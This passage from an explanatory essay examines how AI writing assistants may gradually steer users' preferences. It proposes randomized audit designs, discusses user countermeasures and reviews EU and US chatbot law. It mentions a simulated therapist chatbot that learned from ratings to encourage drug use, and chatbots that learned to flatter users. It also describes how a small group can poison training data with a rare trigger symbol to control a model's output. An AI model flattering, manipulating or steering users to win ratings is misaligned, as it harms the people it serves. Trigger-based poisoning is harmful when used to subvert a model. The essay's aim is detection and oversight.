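The participants were volunteers whom the researchers had contacted personally, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The experiment also measured clicks rather than preferences, and it assumed that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how a person responds to the next. That assumption is reasonable for a swap that people don't notice, but gradual steering depends on effects that carry over from one interaction to the next. An audit of an assistant therefore has to randomise people, whereas Powermeter could randomise searches.

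### An audit of an assistant

An auditor could randomly assign people to three groups for six months. One group writes without an assistant. Another gets a frozen assistant, which still reacts to edits and keeps notes but gets no updates to its rule. The third gets the ordinary product, with updates as the developer releases them. Comparing the first two groups shows how the frozen assistant affects people, and comparing the last two shows what the updates add. To test the effect of update speed, the auditor would need a fourth group that gets updates less often.

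Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, every month, and after a four-week break in which nobody uses an assistant. Participants could choose between pairs of messages that differ in length, warmth or structure. People should write these messages, so that participants don't choose one just because they recognise the assistant's style. Participants would also write some messages alone and guess how their colleagues would rate each pair. After the break, the auditor would tell them the colleagues' real ratings and let them choose again. Any remaining difference between the groups is probably a change in preferences.

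Steering also requires a direction, so before looking at the results, the auditor should score the same pairs with the developer's reward and record which tastes would be easiest for the assistant to satisfy. If the third group moves further towards those tastes than the second group does, the updates are steering people.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the shift. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is

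n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the shift in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Adjusting for people's answers at the start reduces this number. If those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, the auditor needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people. The last column below also allows for 30% of participants dropping out.

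| Shift to detect | People per group | With adjustment for first answers | Recruits for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 200 | 860 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | 800 | 3,430 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 3,200 | 13,720 |

If users' tastes for pleasantries vary with a standard deviation of one line, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is a tenth of a line. Repeated refitting added half a line to Ruth's taste. A shift that large would be much easier to detect, requiring about 63 people per group even without the adjustment.

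Colleagues read each other's messages, so the auditor should assign whole teams to the same group. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, this raises the number of recruits in the middle row to about 4,800, more than twice as many as in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Keeping a third of them away from assistants for six months may be the hardest part. People who badly want an assistant would be most likely to drop out or cheat, which would bias the comparison.

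Powermeter needed no help from Google because a browser can rearrange a page, but an auditor can't freeze a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer would have to keep an old version running, assign users to versions at random, and disclose the dates of updates and the reward it trains on. It probably already assigns users at random when it tests updates, so the easiest audit might be to add questions about preferences to one of those tests and leave some users on the old version for longer. Without the developer's cooperation, an auditor could still ask half the participants to turn memory off, but this would test only part of the inner loop.

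### What users can do

To check for steering, Ruth can delete the assistant's notes about her and see how its drafts change. But this doesn't affect the model's weights or her own habits. If her tastes have already changed, the assistant's new notes will reflect the changed tastes. She could also review her habits one at a time, which is roughly how a learner avoids swap regret.

Switching to another provider is a stronger threat. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, people change to suit a firm's algorithm only as far as the service is worth it to them. The firm's performative power is then at most 2L times the surplus, where L is now the largest change a person can make per unit of effort and the surplus is the service's value beyond that of the best alternative. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition can leave neither with any power.

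Memory probably increases the surplus, since a new assistant would have to learn Ruth's preferences again. Taking her notes with her would reduce it, although the notes would also carry over any tastes the first assistant had given her. A more basic limitation of the model here is that its users adapt deliberately and know what they give up by adapting. A taste that drifts over a year may never feel like a loss, so Ruth might have no reason to leave.

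Users can have more influence on the outer loop if they act together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that makes up a fraction α of the people whose data a firm trains on. The group agrees on a signal, such as an unusual symbol, and attaches it to examples with the label it wants. If the firm trains the best possible classifier on the data, the group can get its label on a share S of the cases that carry the signal whenever α is at least

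ξ / (1 − S + ξ),

where ξ is how common the signal is among everyone else. (This is for the least favourable case, in which the data otherwise point firmly to a different label.) For 90% success with a signal that one person in a thousand uses anyway, about 1% of people is enough. If half of all people already use the signal, the formula requires 83%.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés, training a language model to tag each with skills. A group that inserted a rare character into its résumés and changed their labels could consistently control the model's output with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the training set. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, and even then it could reliably get the skill onto the model's list but not to the top.

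Assistant users may be better placed than freelancers to influence a model, because their ratings act as the labels. Suppose thousands of users put a rare symbol in their requests and accept only short drafts. If the developer retrains on those acceptances, the model might learn to write briefly whenever it sees the symbol. Nobody seems to have tried this with an assistant, and the developer could filter the symbol out. The tactic also wouldn't change the drafts of people who don't use the symbol.

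Joining such a group may not be worthwhile. If taking part imposes a burden c and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the group's success exceeds c/(1 − γ). With a burden of 0.1 and outsiders getting half the benefit, success must exceed 20%. If outsiders get 90%, joining is never worthwhile. Their share could be that high because anyone could type the symbol once the model had learned it.

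Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on success that a group can calculate even if it knows only part of what the others are doing.

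### Does European law reach gradual steering?

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

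Lawyers disagree about how much intent the ban requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators widened the original proposal to include distortion that is an effect of a practice but not its aim. DLA Piper reads the European Commission's non-binding guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or deployer intends significant harm. Recital 29 of the Act supports the broader reading, since it states that intent to harm is not necessary if the manipulative practice caused the harm.

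On that reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that had learned from ratings to encourage drug use, as the simulated therapist did. It would almost certainly not cover Ruth's growing taste for long messages, because the harm is too small. Cases in between would be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to show what people would have decided without the steering, and for a gradual change that takes something like the audit above.

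The EU's Digital Services Act deals with recommendations more directly. Article 38 requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This applies whatever the platform intends, and it lets users escape the part of the inner loop that responds to them personally. But users have to choose the unprofiled feed, and it may still rank items using a model trained on everyone's clicks, so the outer loop can remain. It's also unclear whether a writing assistant would count as a recommender system. Article 40 may be more useful for detection because it gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data to study systemic risks.

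### American chatbot laws

At least eleven US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. The laws' strictest rules mostly protect minors.

| Law | Takes effect | Some of its rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, reminders to take breaks |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Reasonable measures against manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship |
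| New York S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Ban on twelve features, including flattery |
| California SB 1119 | mostly 1 July 2027 | Memory off by default, time limits, measures against excessive flattery |

A July 2025 draft of California's SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the law as passed lacks the stronger limits on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon.

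The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) goes furthest in covering unintended steering. It defines most of the banned features by what the chatbot produces, so a chatbot that learned to flatter from users' ratings would violate it even if nobody had intended the flattery. The bill also bans using information about a minor's personal matters more than twelve hours after learning it, or in a later session, which would make it harder to tailor influence to one child over time. The state could seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. But slowly changing a child's tastes would be legal if no single reply had a banned feature.

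California's SB 1119 (CalMatters, 2026) defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that has the substantial effect of impairing a user's autonomy, whether or not that effect was intended. But the law bans dark patterns only in the controls for its own safety features, such as time limits, and not in the conversation itself.

SB 1119 also requires a risk assessment before any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A developer that retrains every few hours could change a chatbot a great deal over a year without any one update being material. Independent audits, which must begin by 2029 and recur every two years, could catch this if the auditors compared versions far enough apart. The auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, but their job is to check whether the company follows the law, and nothing requires them to measure whether children's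 preferences have changed.

Neither New York's ban nor SB 1119's limits on memory and flattery would protect Ruth, because she is an adult. Both laws also exempt some workplace software. General consumer-protection law can still protect adults. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states used it to sue OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. But an assistant can gradually change what someone likes without saying anything false, and it isn't clear that a law against deception would cover that.
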